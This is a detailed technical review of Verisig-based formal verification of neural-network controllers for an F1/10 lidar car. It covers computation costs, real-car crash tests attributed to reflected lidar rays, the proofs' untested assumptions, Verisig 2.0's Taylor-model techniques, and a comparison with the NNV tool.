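Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the network accounts for roughly 10% of the verification time and that the plant is therefore the greater obstacle. That figure fits the 64-neuron controllers, where the network's share is 8 to 12%, but the share roughly doubles to 17 to 20% for the 128-neuron controllers. Verifying the plant still takes most of the time at both widths.

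Dividing the times by the number of paths gives a fairer comparison, because a controller with more paths needs more of every kind of computation. On average, the network's part takes about 260 seconds per path with 64 neurons per layer and about 1,500 with 128, nearly six times as long. The rest of the computation increases from about 2,600 to 6,800 seconds, or 2.6 times as long. If both kept growing at these rates, the network would take a third of the total time at 256 neurons per layer and just over half at 512, though two widths are not much to base a forecast on. Adding layers should increase the time less than widening them. In tests on the Mountain Car networks, Verisig's running time grew only in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer repeats the same computation.

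The rest of the time grew too, which is odd because the car and the hallway are the same for both widths. The most likely reason is that the joined system includes the network's variables, so Flow\* has to track 256 of them instead of 128 even while the car is moving. If so, some of the time in the plant's column is caused by the network, and the percentages understate the network's share.

### Exponential cost and three paths

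The path counts in the table seem at odds with the exponential growth in computation that Ivanov and colleagues attribute to extra lidar rays. If each of 21 rays could independently hit either of two walls, a single scan would produce about two million combinations, and 41 rays would produce about two trillion. Yet the verified controllers averaged at most about three paths per slice over a whole run. For the first DDPG controller, 100 slices produced 132 paths in total, so at least 68 slices never split.

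The low averages are consistent with the claim, because the exponential figure describes the worst case, which the slices are meant to avoid. A thinner slice leaves fewer rays in doubt and so produces fewer paths, but more slices are then needed. The averages also include only the runs that finished, so a network whose paths multiplied out of control would be listed in the table as unfinished and left out of the average.

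A rough calculation shows how exponential growth can look this mild. If splits happen at random, at a rate proportional to the number of rays and to the slice width, the average number of paths grows exponentially with the product of the two, because each new path can split again. The three 64-neuron TD3 controllers averaged 2.56 paths with 21 rays and 0.5 cm slices. At the same slice width, 41 rays would give about 6 paths, 61 rays about 15, and the full scan of 1,081 rays about 10²¹. Cutting the slices to 0.2 cm would reduce the average for 41 rays to 2.08.

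Ivanov and colleagues ran that last case, and the average was 2.10. The agreement may be luck, since it rests on a single network, but it shows how the average can stay small despite steep exponential growth when the slices are thin. Slicing can't limit the growth indefinitely, because the error intervals of the Taylor models add some width however thin the slice is.

### The limit at 41 rays

The evidence is sparse beyond 21 rays. Ivanov and colleagues used TD3 to train four networks, one with 64 neurons and one with 128 for each of 41 and 61 rays. Verification made progress only on the 64-neuron network with 41 rays. It needed 0.2 cm slices, and 98 of the 100 finished, after 324 core-hours. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two slices, which were still running after 24 hours.

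Ivanov and colleagues describe around 40 rays as the most that Verisig can handle. Their proof for the 41-ray network leaves out two strips of the starting range, each 2 mm wide, so strictly that controller isn't verified. The largest scan with a complete proof has 21 rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, so 41 is about 4% of it and 21 is about 2%. When they presented Verisig 2.0 a year later, they still gave 41 as the largest number of measurements in evaluations of closed-loop methods, and they went back to 21 for their own test on the car.

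The plant accounted for almost all the extra time with 41 rays. Per path, the network's part took about 300 seconds, hardly more than with 21 rays, while the rest roughly doubled to 5,400 seconds, so the network's share fell to 5%. Doubling the rays doubles the number of cosine formulas to bound at every scan but only adds some weights to the network's first layer.

It is uncertain how far the failures at 61 rays generalise, since there was only one network of each size. Two of the 12 networks with 21 rays also failed, and if Ivanov and colleagues had trained only those two, 21 rays might also have seemed too many to verify. Networks with more rays are probably harder to verify, though, since all six TD3 networks with 21 rays passed and none of the four with more rays passed completely.

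### Thin slices as a sign of a sensitive network

Ivanov and colleagues treat the slice width as a measure of the network itself. They argue that a controller that passes only with thin slices is less robust to changes in its input.

Suppose two copies of the car start 5 mm apart and receive slightly different scans, and the network steers one of them one degree further to the right when both are at top speed. By the next scan their headings differ by half a degree, which adds about 9 mm to the gap over the next metre. Their scans now differ more, and so may their next steering angles. A network that gave both copies nearly the same angle would have kept them close together. The tool has to enclose every copy in the slice, so a sensitive network needs a thinner slice to keep the outline clear of the walls for all 70 rounds.

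The two training algorithms differ sharply by this measure. All six of the 21-ray TD3 networks passed with 0.5 cm slices. Of the six DDPG networks, one passed at 0.5 cm, three needed 0.2 cm, and two never passed. If the algorithm made no difference, all six TD3 networks would be among the seven that passed at 0.5 cm only about once in 130 cases. Network width had no such effect, since the 128-neuron TD3 networks passed with the same slice size as the 64-neuron ones, though verifying them took longer.

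Simulations support this reading. Ivanov and colleagues plotted runs from many starting positions for two DDPG networks that had needed 0.2 cm slices and, for contrast, two TD3 networks that had passed at 0.5 cm. The DDPG networks took drastically different routes depending on where the car started. All four networks had been verified, so in the model even these scattered routes stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. The slice width therefore provides information that the verdict of "safe" leaves out, and they found that the two sensitive networks also behaved unsafely on the real car.

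The measure is crude, with only three possible widths, and it doesn't depend on the network alone. The 41-ray network was trained with TD3 like the others, yet it needed 0.2 cm slices, probably because more rays give the tool more chances to split. The lidar model matters even more. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* added sensor noise to the model in 2023 and began with slices of 0.0025 cm, 200 times thinner than 0.5 cm. A comparison of slice widths is fair only between networks that read the same number of rays in the same model, as the 12 with 21 rays do.

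Ivanov and colleagues also conclude that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. The third 128-neuron TD3 controller passed on its widest slices in 151 core-hours, while the third 64-neuron DDPG controller, with less than a third as many weights, never passed. Among the controllers that passed, however, size affected verification time more than smoothness did. Even with 100 thin slices, the sensitive 64-neuron DDPG controller that passed took 115 core-hours, less than any of the 128-neuron networks.

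## What happened when the controllers drove the real car

After the proofs, Ivanov and colleagues tested the real car with each of the 12 networks that read 21 lidar rays. They ran each network 20 times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. For ten of the runs they covered most of the hallway's reflective surfaces (the modified hallway), and for the other ten they left it as it was (the unmodified hallway). Each run lasted seven seconds, as in the proofs.

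A run counted as safe if the car hit no wall. The proofs use a stricter standard, which requires the car's centre of mass to stay at least 0.3 m from both walls. A run in which the car clears the inner corner by a centimetre counts as safe, but would violate the property in the model. Recounting the runs by the stricter standard is difficult because the recordings contain lidar scans but no true positions, as *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* points out. The number of crashes is therefore a lower bound on how often the real car came within 0.3 m of a wall.

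### Results of the 240 runs

| Controller | Slice width in the proof | Safe runs, modified hallway | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | not finished | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
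| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | not finished | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

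The car completed 109 of 120 runs safely in the modified hallway (91%) and 72 of 120 in the unmodified one (60%). Every controller crashed at least once in the unmodified hallway, including all ten verified ones. Two controllers crashed there every time, and one of these, the first 64-neuron DDPG controller, had a complete proof.

The two training algorithms did about equally well in the modified hallway, with 54 safe runs out of 60 for DDPG and 55 for TD3. With the reflective surfaces exposed, DDPG fell to 22 and TD3 to 50. The drop for TD3 is small enough to be chance, so the reflective surfaces harmed almost only the DDPG controllers.

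The table's count of safe runs for the second 128-neuron TD3 controller in the unmodified hallway is in doubt. The final version of the paper reports 5 out of 10, but the preprint that Ivanov and colleagues posted in October 2019 reports 9. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification*, which reused the recordings in 2023, also reports 90% for this controller. The totals here follow the final version. With the preprint's figure, TD3 would have 54 safe runs in the unmodified hallway, practically the same as in the modified one.

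### Reflected rays that read as open space

A lidar measures distance using the light that comes back to it. A rough wall scatters light in all directions, so some of it always returns, but a polished surface acts more like a mirror and can reflect the whole ray away from the sensor. The network then receives the maximum range of 5 m, as it would in a long, empty hallway. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* mentions metallic surfaces as one source of these missing rays and adds that some surfaces may deflect a ray only at certain angles, so a fault can come and go as the car moves.

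For a car in the middle of the hallway, a ray that meets the wall at 45 degrees should read about 1.06 m, but if the ray goes missing, it reads 5 m, an error of nearly 4 m. The network has no memory of the previous scan, which still showed the wall, so its input is much like one from a hallway with an opening, and the network uses openings to find the corner. A few missing rays on the right could plausibly make the car turn in too early, and missing rays straight ahead could hide the far wall and delay the turn.

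For each hallway, Ivanov and colleagues published one scan that led to a crash. In the scan from the unmodified hallway, several rays are missing at once around the turn. The lidar also had faults in the modified hallway because the team couldn't eliminate every reflection, and they attribute the 11 crashes there to the remaining reflections.

A later test on the same recordings gives some idea of how far the real scans were from the modelled ones. In *ModelGuard*, Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021) compared 88 of the recorded lidar measurements with the output of a neural network that predicts all 21 readings from the car's position and heading. For each measurement, they searched the hallway for a position and heading at which the prediction would match. They made the test lenient by ignoring the four worst rays in every comparison, because missing rays caused such large deviations.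 They also allowed each of the other 17 rays to be off by about a tenth of the full scale, or roughly half a metre if the scale is linear from 0 to 5 m.

Even so, the search found a match for only 55 of the 88 scans. Some of the other 33 may still have had a match, because on average the search had ruled out only about 60% of the possible positions and headings when it stopped. The network making the predictions may also have had errors. But when the search did find a match, it usually found it quickly, so many of the 33 were probably scans that the model can't produce from anywhere in the hallway.

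### Reproducing the crashes in simulation

If missing rays caused the crashes, dropping rays in the simulator should make the simulated car crash too. Ivanov and colleagues tested this with four of the verified controllers, two from each algorithm. They repeated their earlier simulations with five rays missing at random around the turn, similar to the pattern in the crash scan from the unmodified hallway.

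| Controller | Safe in simulation, five rays missing | Safe on the real car, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

All four controllers have complete proofs, so none of them can crash in the model from the permitted starting positions unless rays are missing. The motion equations, the networks and the hallway were the same as before, so the missing rays must account for every simulated crash. As far as ten runs can show, the percentages also fit the real runs. The worst match is the first DDPG controller, which crashed in all ten, but a controller that is safe 24% of the time would still do that about 6% of the time.

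The researchers chose the fault pattern after looking at a scan from a real crash, so the match between simulated and real crash rates is not a prediction. They also applied the same simple pattern to all four controllers, while the real faults depend on which surfaces the car is passing. The simulation shows that missing rays are enough to produce crashes at about the observed rates, but it doesn't rule out that a late steering response or an error in the motion model contributed to some of the real crashes.

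Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the fault but couldn't train a network to withstand it. They varied the starting conditions during training and added noise to the measurements, both standard ways of preparing a simulated controller for reality. They attribute the failure to how far a reflected reading can be from the correct one. Training with a few centimetres of noise teaches a network to tolerate errors of that size. Teaching it to ignore sudden long readings is harder, because a perfect lidar also produces them at a real corner.

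The researchers suggest convolutional or recurrent networks as possible remedies, but leave them for future work. A recurrent network should help because it carries over information from earlier scans. The car travels only 24 cm between scans, so a wall that was 1 m away can't be 5 m away a tenth of a second later unless the ray has just cleared a corner. A later proof for the same car instead uses a second network to repair the scan before it reaches the controller.

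A controller trained in simulation can work on a real car. *End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a controller trained on lidar readings from many different simulated tracks. Without further adjustment, it drove a real F1TENTH car on a track with sharp turns and randomly placed obstacles. The result is encouraging for varied training, but it is relevant to the hallway crashes only if the track's walls also deflected lidar rays.

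### Did verification predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the modified hallway that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". They don't calculate a correlation, but it is easy to check by combining the results of the proofs with the results of the runs:

| Group | Safe runs, modified hallway | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (10 controllers) | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
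| Not verified (2 controllers) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Verified with 0.5 cm slices (7) | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified only with 0.2 cm slices (3) | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

In the modified hallway, which the claim is about, the verified controllers were safe in 90% of their runs and the two unverified ones in 95%. The correlation between being verified and finishing a run safely is −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is effectively zero. Ivanov and colleagues made the claim in the same words in the 2019 preprint, when they had complete proofs for only 7 of the 12 controllers. Those seven were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the other five in 45 of 50, so there was almost no difference then either.

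The claim is more reasonable if it means only that controllers with a proof usually drove safely in a hallway that resembled the model. The 90 safe runs out of 100 support that. But the experiment hardly tested for a correlation, because the two unverified controllers may be just as safe in the model as the other ten. To find out whether verification predicts safe driving, the researchers would also have had to run controllers known to crash in the model.

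There were too few runs for fine comparisons between controllers. A controller with no crashes in ten runs could still have a true crash rate of nearly 26%, at 95% confidence. The 11 crashes in the modified hallway were distributed among the controllers about as expected by chance. If every run had the same 9% risk of a crash, about 4.6 of the 12 controllers would be expected to have no crashes, 4.6 to have one, 2.1 to have two and 0.7 to have three or more. The actual numbers were 4, 6, 1 and 1. The results from the modified hallway therefore don't show that any of these controllers was safer than another.

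In the unmodified hallway, 64% of the verified controllers' runs were safe, against 40% for the unverified controllers, but this advantage disappears when the training algorithm is the same. All six TD3 controllers are in the verified group and raise its average. The unverified group has only two controllers, both trained with DDPG, one with 8 safe runs and one with none. Among the DDPG controllers, the four verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 runs (35%) and the two unverified ones in 8 of 20 (40%).

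The effect of slice width is also hard to separate from that of the training algorithm, because six of the seven controllers that passed with 0.5 cm slices are TD3 controllers. Those seven were safe in 74% of their runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 40% for the controllers that needed 0.2 cm slices. The difference seems to support the idea that a network that needs thin slices is sensitive to its input and will cope badly with faulty scans, but it could also come from the algorithm. The one DDPG controller that passed with 0.5 cm slices was safe in only 2 of 10 runs, while a DDPG controller that needed 0.2 cm slices was safe in 8.

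The training algorithm does stand out. If it made no difference, randomly dividing the 12 controllers into two groups of six would put TD3 as far ahead as it was in the unmodified hallway only about once in 115 cases. TD3 may produce smoother networks, and smooth networks may both pass with wide slices and work despite missing rays. In that case, slice width would be a useful warning sign after all, because of its link to the training algorithm. The data can't settle this, because all the TD3 controllers passed at the same width and six DDPG controllers are too few to show a trend on their own.

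Two of the six researchers, Ivanov and Pappas, later described the result more soberly. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which they co-wrote, cites the 2020 work as showing that networks verified as safe in simulation can still perform poorly in the real world. The figures support this description much better than they support a strong correlation.

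### Why a crash does not refute the theorem

The theorem for each verified controller is that if the car starts in the permitted range, moves according to the equations and receives readings according to the lidar formula, it stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. If the real car crashes, at least one of these conditions was false in that run, provided the proof is correct.

The theorem is false only if the car can come too close to a wall within the model, starting from a permitted position and receiving the modelled readings. Such a run would mean an error in Verisig, in Flow\* or in how the researchers entered the problem. The simulated crashes with five missing rays don't refute the theorem, because the lidar formula in the proof never produces a missing ray.

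The verified controllers crashed 46 times, 10 times in the modified hallway and 36 times in the unmodified one. If the proofs are correct, each crash involved some difference between the model and the real car or hallway. A crash by an unverified controller is less informative, because the cause might be either a wrong model or a bad network that would also crash in the model. The proofs don't show what the difference was, so the researchers needed the recorded scans.

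Such a difference can appear even without a physical car. Prebet et al. (2025) proved a car controller safe and used conditions from the proof to monitor or verify neural networks. Their proof holds for any choice of the model's parameters and lets reaction time and braking power vary within bounds, so it depends much less on particular numbers than the F1/10 proofs do. They still found a significant gap between their formal model and the simulator that came with the task.

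Crashes matter to the proofs because a theorem about the model is useful for a real car only as far as its assumptions hold for that car or the controller can tolerate their failure. In 2020, how far the assumptions held or their failure could be tolerated varied a good deal from one assumption to the next.

### Assumptions that failed and assumptions nobody tested

The assumption that every lidar ray returns failed, and this caused crashes. Scans recorded before crashes have missing rays, covering the reflective surfaces cut crashes from 48 to 11, and adding missing rays to the simulator made verified controllers crash. The second result is especially useful evidence because the controllers, the car and the shape of the hallway were the same in both sets of runs.

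The proofs also wrongly assume that returning rays are exact, though there is no sign that this did much harm. Ivanov and colleagues parked the car at a known position and heading, took several scans and compared the measured ray lengths with the formula's predictions. More than 90% of the rays that weren't reflected came within 5 cm. That is good agreement for such a simple formula, but if nearly 10% of rays are off by more than 5 cm, a scan of 21 could contain one or two of them.

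The researchers think the larger errors came mostly from measuring the car's heading imprecisely. That is plausible because a small change in heading greatly changes the distance measured along rays nearly parallel to a wall. If so, the figure understates the lidar's accuracy. The check was also limited because the car was standing still, while the proofs concern a car that is moving and turning.

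The motion model sets the slip angle to zero, which assumes that the car doesn't slip sideways. The researchers give no measurements to support their view that this barely reduces accuracy, and they didn't test whether it contributed to any crash. They say standard validation techniques could supply worst-case error bounds for the motion model, but they didn't compute any, so the assumption that the motion equations are exact remains untested.

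Sensing errors may have mattered more than motion errors. The controllers were safe in 91% of the runs in the modified hallway, where the same motion errors would have been present. Stellenbosch University had a similar experience with another F1TENTH car, on which controllers that plan ahead with a model of the car's motion at first failed to complete a lap at their target speeds. The university attributed this mainly to errors in the car's estimate of its own position rather than to the motion model. The car estimated its position from lidar with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about the position and gives more weight to those that fit the scans.

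The same investigation found that the particle filter did badly in long, smooth hallways, which have few landmarks. This is a problem for testing the 2020 motion model after the fact, because the recordings don't include the car's true positions. The researchers who reused the recordings in 2023 estimated the positions with a particle filter that itself relies on the bicycle model, so their estimates can't serve as an independent check on that model.

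The model assumes that the steering responds instantly to each scan, with no delay for computing the steering angle or turning the wheels. The researchers report no measurements of either delay on the real car. Even a 20-millisecond delay would matter a little, because in that time the car covers about 5 cm at top speed and its heading changes by 1.6 degrees at full lock. A smooth network would probably correct for this at the next scan, but a sensitive one might not.

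The proofs cover a 20 cm range of sideways starting positions but assume one exact heading, straight down the hallway, and one exact speed. Nobody can put a car down at exactly zero degrees. A one-degree error would carry it 14 cm sideways over 8 m if the network did not correct it, which is more than half the width of the starting range. Strictly speaking, then, probably none of the 240 runs began in a state that the proofs cover, yet 181 of them were safe. The researchers did not vary the heading or speed to see how much error each controller could tolerate.

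They could have relaxed this assumption within the proof, but only with more computation. Allowing a small range of starting headings would require Verisig to slice the headings as well as the positions. With ten heading slices for each position slice, a proof that took 53 core-hours would take at least 530, even if each piece were no harder than before. A range of starting speeds could add even more computation. In a separate test with one car following another, Ivanov and colleagues found that uncertainty about the starting speed enlarged the computed set of states much more than uncertainty about the starting position did.

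## Faster versions of Verisig, and why NNV was not applied

Proofs that allow for uncertain starting headings or speeds need a faster tool. Ivanov and colleagues released two faster versions of Verisig, in December 2020 and in 2021, and tested both against rival tools. They could not apply any of the rival tools to the car. The reason they gave for not applying one of them, NNV from Vanderbilt University, no longer holds.

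### A polynomial for each neuron

The original Verisig evaluated each neuron's S-shaped curve indirectly, by turning the neuron into a differential equation and solving it with Flow\*. In the December 2020 version, Ivanov and colleagues replaced the equation with a short polynomial and used Taylor's theorem to bound the polynomial's distance from the curve. For a quadratic polynomial around a point c, the theorem gives the error at a point s as the curve's third derivative, taken somewhere between c and s, times (s − c)³/6. A bound on the third derivative therefore gives a bound on the error.

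Their example is a plant with two state variables, x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.5. The controller receives one measurement, y, for which a Taylor model is already available:

y = 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁ ± 0.01

A single sigmoid neuron reads y and computes σ(0.2y + 0.1). The tool finds a Taylor model for the neuron in five steps:

1. It bounds y by taking each term at its own extremes, which gives −0.03 to 0.884. (The terms can't all reach their extremes together, so the tightest bounds are a little narrower, −0.01 to 0.86.)
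2. It bounds the neuron's weighted sum, s = 0.2y + 0.1, which lies between 0.094 and 0.2768. The midpoint is 0.1854, and no value of s is more than 0.0914 away from it.
3. It expands the sigmoid around the midpoint: σ(s) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(s − 0.1854) − 0.0115(s − 0.1854)².
4. It bounds the error. The third derivative is never larger than 0.124 in size on this interval, so the error is at most 0.124 × 0.0914³/6, or about 0.000016 in either direction. (The bound printed in the article, roughly −0.000015, is correct only at the top end of the interval.)
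5. It substitutes 0.2y + 0.1 for s, with y written out in terms of x₁ and x₂.

The result is the neuron's output as a polynomial in the plant's state variables, plus an error interval. Most of that interval comes from the ±0.01 uncertainty in the measurement, which the neuron shrinks to about ±0.0005. The error from the expansion is about thirty times smaller.

For a whole network, the tool does this for every neuron in the first layer, feeds the resulting Taylor models to the second layer, and so on. It uses the intervals from step 2 only to bound the errors. Each layer passes its polynomials to the next, which preserves the connections between the lidar readings, as in the original version.

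A higher-order polynomial gives a tighter bound, and the tool can look up the coefficients for the derivatives in a precomputed table. Narrower inputs also tighten the bound. With a quadratic, halving the range of the weighted sum cuts the error bound to about an eighth, so the method works well when the starting range is split into thin slices.

### A larger gain than the network's share

Ivanov and colleagues tested the new version on one of the car's 64-neuron controllers, with the starting range cut into 40 slices of 0.5 cm. Each slice took less than an hour to verify, whereas some had taken more than a day with the original Verisig. The gain was similar on their other problems. The time fell from over ten minutes to about half a minute for most Mountain Car slices, and from over nine hours to about 25 minutes for the slices of a cruise-control problem.

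The speedup on the car is surprisingly large. In the 2020 proofs, the network's modes took only 8 to 12% of the running time for 64-neuron controllers, so even evaluating the network instantly should have saved only about a tenth of that time. Ivanov and colleagues explain a smaller speedup on a quadrotor problem the same way, since the plant takes up more of the computation there.

The most likely explanation is that the plant's part of the computation also got faster, because Flow\* had fewer of the network's variables to track while computing the car's motion. If so, the network actually accounted for well over 10% of the computation in 2020.

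### Verisig 2.0: rotating the box

In the December 2020 version, error intervals grow more than they need to, and the problem gets worse from layer to layer. When the tool multiplies two Taylor models, it multiplies the error interval of each by the range of the other's polynomial. It gets that range by putting a box, with sides parallel to the axes, around all the values the polynomials can take. If the set of values is long, thin and tilted, most of the box is empty, but the errors grow as if the values filled it.

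Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums 3a + b and 4a + 2b, where a and b each vary from −1 to 1. The first sum ranges from −4 to 4 and the second from −6 to 6, so a box covering both ranges has an area of 8 × 12 = 96. But both sums depend on the same a and b, so the pairs of values that can occur fill a thin parallelogram with an area of only 8.

Ivanov and colleagues dealt with this in Verisig 2.0 by turning the axes to line up with the set, a technique called preconditioning. The tool takes the matrix of linear coefficients, here with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2), and splits it into an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the axes without stretching anything, and a triangular matrix R:

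- Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).
- R has rows (5, 2.2) and (0, 0.4).

Along the new axes, the two quantities are 5a + 2.2b, which ranges from −7.2 to 7.2, and 0.4b, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. The box around them has an area of 14.4 × 0.8, or about 11.5, close to the true area of 8.

The rotation is based only on the linear terms. This is usually good enough because the tool first rescales every variable to between −1 and 1, and higher powers of such numbers are smaller. The tool applies the S-curve to the rotated part alone, which has no error interval, and then combines the result with the rest of the Taylor model. It chooses a new rotation at every layer.

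### Shrink wrapping

Preconditioning slows the growth of the error intervals but doesn't stop it. Over a long run, the intervals can become a large part of the set, which removes most of the advantage of using polynomials.

For example, a quantity might be known to be 2 + 0.5a ± 0.1, with a between −1 and 1. Subtracting it from itself should give zero, but the tool treats the two errors as unrelated and gets ±0.2. Shrink wrapping replaces the expression with 2 + 0.6a, which covers the same range, 1.4 to 2.6, and has no error interval. The uncertainty is now part of the polynomial, so the tool can track it and the subtraction gives exactly zero.

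Ivanov and colleagues replace the whole set with a box. When there are several quantities, this discards the polynomials' information about how they vary together, so the tool makes the replacement only when the error interval exceeds both one millionth and 1% of the total range. Earlier work on differential equations used a more careful replacement that keeps the set's shape, but in Ivanov and colleagues' first experiments the plain box was no less precise.

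### Why 40 cores hardly helped

Verisig 2.0 can also spread the network over several processor cores. The neurons in a layer all depend on the previous layer and not on one another, so each core can compute a different neuron. Ivanov and colleagues measured the effect on a machine with an Intel Xeon Gold 6248 processor running at 2.5 GHz. The car problem was a single 0.5 cm slice from the middle of the starting range. These are five of their 17 tests, with times in seconds:

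| Problem | Hidden layers | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Older Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10 car | 2 × 64 neurons | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 |
| Mountain Car, small network | 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 |
| Mountain Car, wide network | 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | not verified |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 |

On one core, Verisig 2.0 verified the car 14 times as fast as the older version did, but using all 40 cores saved only another four minutes. Ivanov and colleagues note that extra cores help most with wide networks, because the network then makes up more of the computation. The car's network probably makes up too little of it for the extra cores to help much. If the cores had divided the network's work perfectly, a saving of four minutes would mean that the network took only about 7% of the one-core time.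 The rest is spent computing the car's motion and the lidar formulas, which still run on a single core.

The extra cores would be more useful if each worked on its own slice. If all 40 slices were as hard as this one, they would finish in about an hour that way, compared with 38 hours if all the cores worked on one slice at a time.

The times in the 2021 paper don't fit those in the December 2020 article. Ivanov and colleagues describe the older Verisig in the 2021 test as a tool that also passes Taylor models through the network, which would make it the December 2020 version. But that version took under an hour on every slice in the article, while the older tool in the 2021 paper took more than 14 hours on one. They may have tested the original Verisig instead. The problem may also have been harder, since the starting set printed in the 2021 paper lets the car's speed vary by 2.5 mm per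 second in either direction, and uncertainty about speed takes a lot of computation to handle. Only times from the same paper can safely be compared.

The 2021 test also covers just one of the 40 slices, so it isn't a new proof for the whole starting range.

### The mixed-integer alternative

Many tools that check a network in isolation encode it as an optimization problem and pass that to a commercial solver. Ivanov and colleagues built such an encoding for S-curves to compare with their own method. They enclosed each curve between two chains of about 100 straight segments, with an error of at most about 0.0001. A yes-or-no variable for each segment indicates whether the neuron's input falls on it. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is linear except that some variables must be whole numbers.

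In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of segments. It was about as fast as the December 2020 Verisig on small networks, but slower as the networks or their input ranges grew. On the cruise-control network, most runs took more than an hour, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped some after 24 hours. For the runs that finished, the error was about ten times Verisig's.

NNV was not tried on the car because the solver would need a separate range for every lidar ray. Suppose the car faces straight ahead and could be anywhere in a 10 cm wide strip in the middle of the 1.5 m hallway. The rays pointing directly left and directly right each read between 0.7 and 0.8 m, and the two readings always add up to 1.5 m. Given only the two ranges, the solver must also include scans in which both rays read 0.7 m or both read 0.8 m, as if the hallway could be anything from 1.4 to 1.6 m wide.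 With 21 rays, this makes the range of possible steering angles far too wide.

One could add constraints tying the rays together, but constraints in such a program must be linear, and the formula for a ray's length is nonlinear because it divides by a cosine.

### How NNV works

NNV handles the whole control loop, as Verisig does. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe a tool that uses one kind of set for the network and another for the plant. For the network it mainly uses star sets. A star set consists of all the points

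x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are numbers that have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a star set with its centre at (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the conditions that α₁ and α₂ are not negative and add up to at most 1.

A layer's weights and offsets change only a star set's centre and directions, not its inequalities, so NNV can apply them exactly with little computation. It can also handle ReLU neurons exactly. If a star set contains both positive and negative sums, NNV cuts it in two at zero and treats each part separately. This doesn't work for a tanh neuron, whose curve is smooth, so NNV has to enclose the result in a larger set.

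For a plant with nonlinear equations, NNV calls CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich. CORA represents the plant's possible states by zonotopes, which are star sets whose α's each vary independently between −1 and 1. In each round of the control loop, NNV computes the network's possible outputs, CORA computes the states the plant can reach under those outputs, and NNV passes the result back to the network.

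Tran and colleagues tried NNV on a cruise-control network that has to keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. They had trained the network on a linear model of the two cars, and NNV proved it safe on that model with the lead car starting at 29 to 30 metres per second. When they switched to a continuous-time model with a tiny friction term, NNV found the network unsafe. The F1/10 proofs also rely on exact motion equations, so they may not hold if the car moves slightly differently.

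### The comparison with Verisig

In 2020 NNV didn't support hybrid plants such as the car with its lidar, so Ivanov and colleagues compared it with Verisig on cruise control. They adjusted both tools to take roughly the same time and followed the two cars for five seconds after the lead car braked. NNV's final set was more than three times as large as that of the December 2020 version of Verisig when the lead car's starting position was uncertain by 1 m, and twice as large when it was uncertain by 2 m. Verisig took 50 to 100% longer per slice.

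They attribute the difference mostly to the handover between the network and the plant. Verisig treats both as one system and carries the same polynomials through it, while NNV converts between two kinds of set in every round and loses some precision each time.

In 2021 Ivanov and colleagues marked NNV "N/A" for the car and the other hybrid plants. They ran it on the 13 remaining tests, but it proved none of the properties because its sets grew too large in 11 and it crashed in the other two. ReachNN\*, which approximates a network by sampling its outputs, was also not applicable to the car because it can't handle hybrid plants.

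Verisig's developers ran both comparisons on networks with smooth neurons, which suit Verisig and not NNV. They looked for better settings and reported finding none for NNV on cruise control, but a tool often does better when its own developers run it. One of the problems NNV failed in 2021 was TORA, in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the 2025 round of a tool competition, the NNV team split the same starting set into 384 boxes and verified a sigmoid controller of the same size in two minutes. NNV also verified the competition's cruise-control problem.

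The restriction to plants without switching is also out of date. In *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues list hybrid automata, a standard form of hybrid system, among the plants that NNV accepts. In principle, someone could now write the lidar formulas into the plant as extra modes, as Ivanov and colleagues did for Verisig. The problem would probably still be hard for NNV, because the controllers use tanh and the handover would have to preserve the connections between 21 rays.

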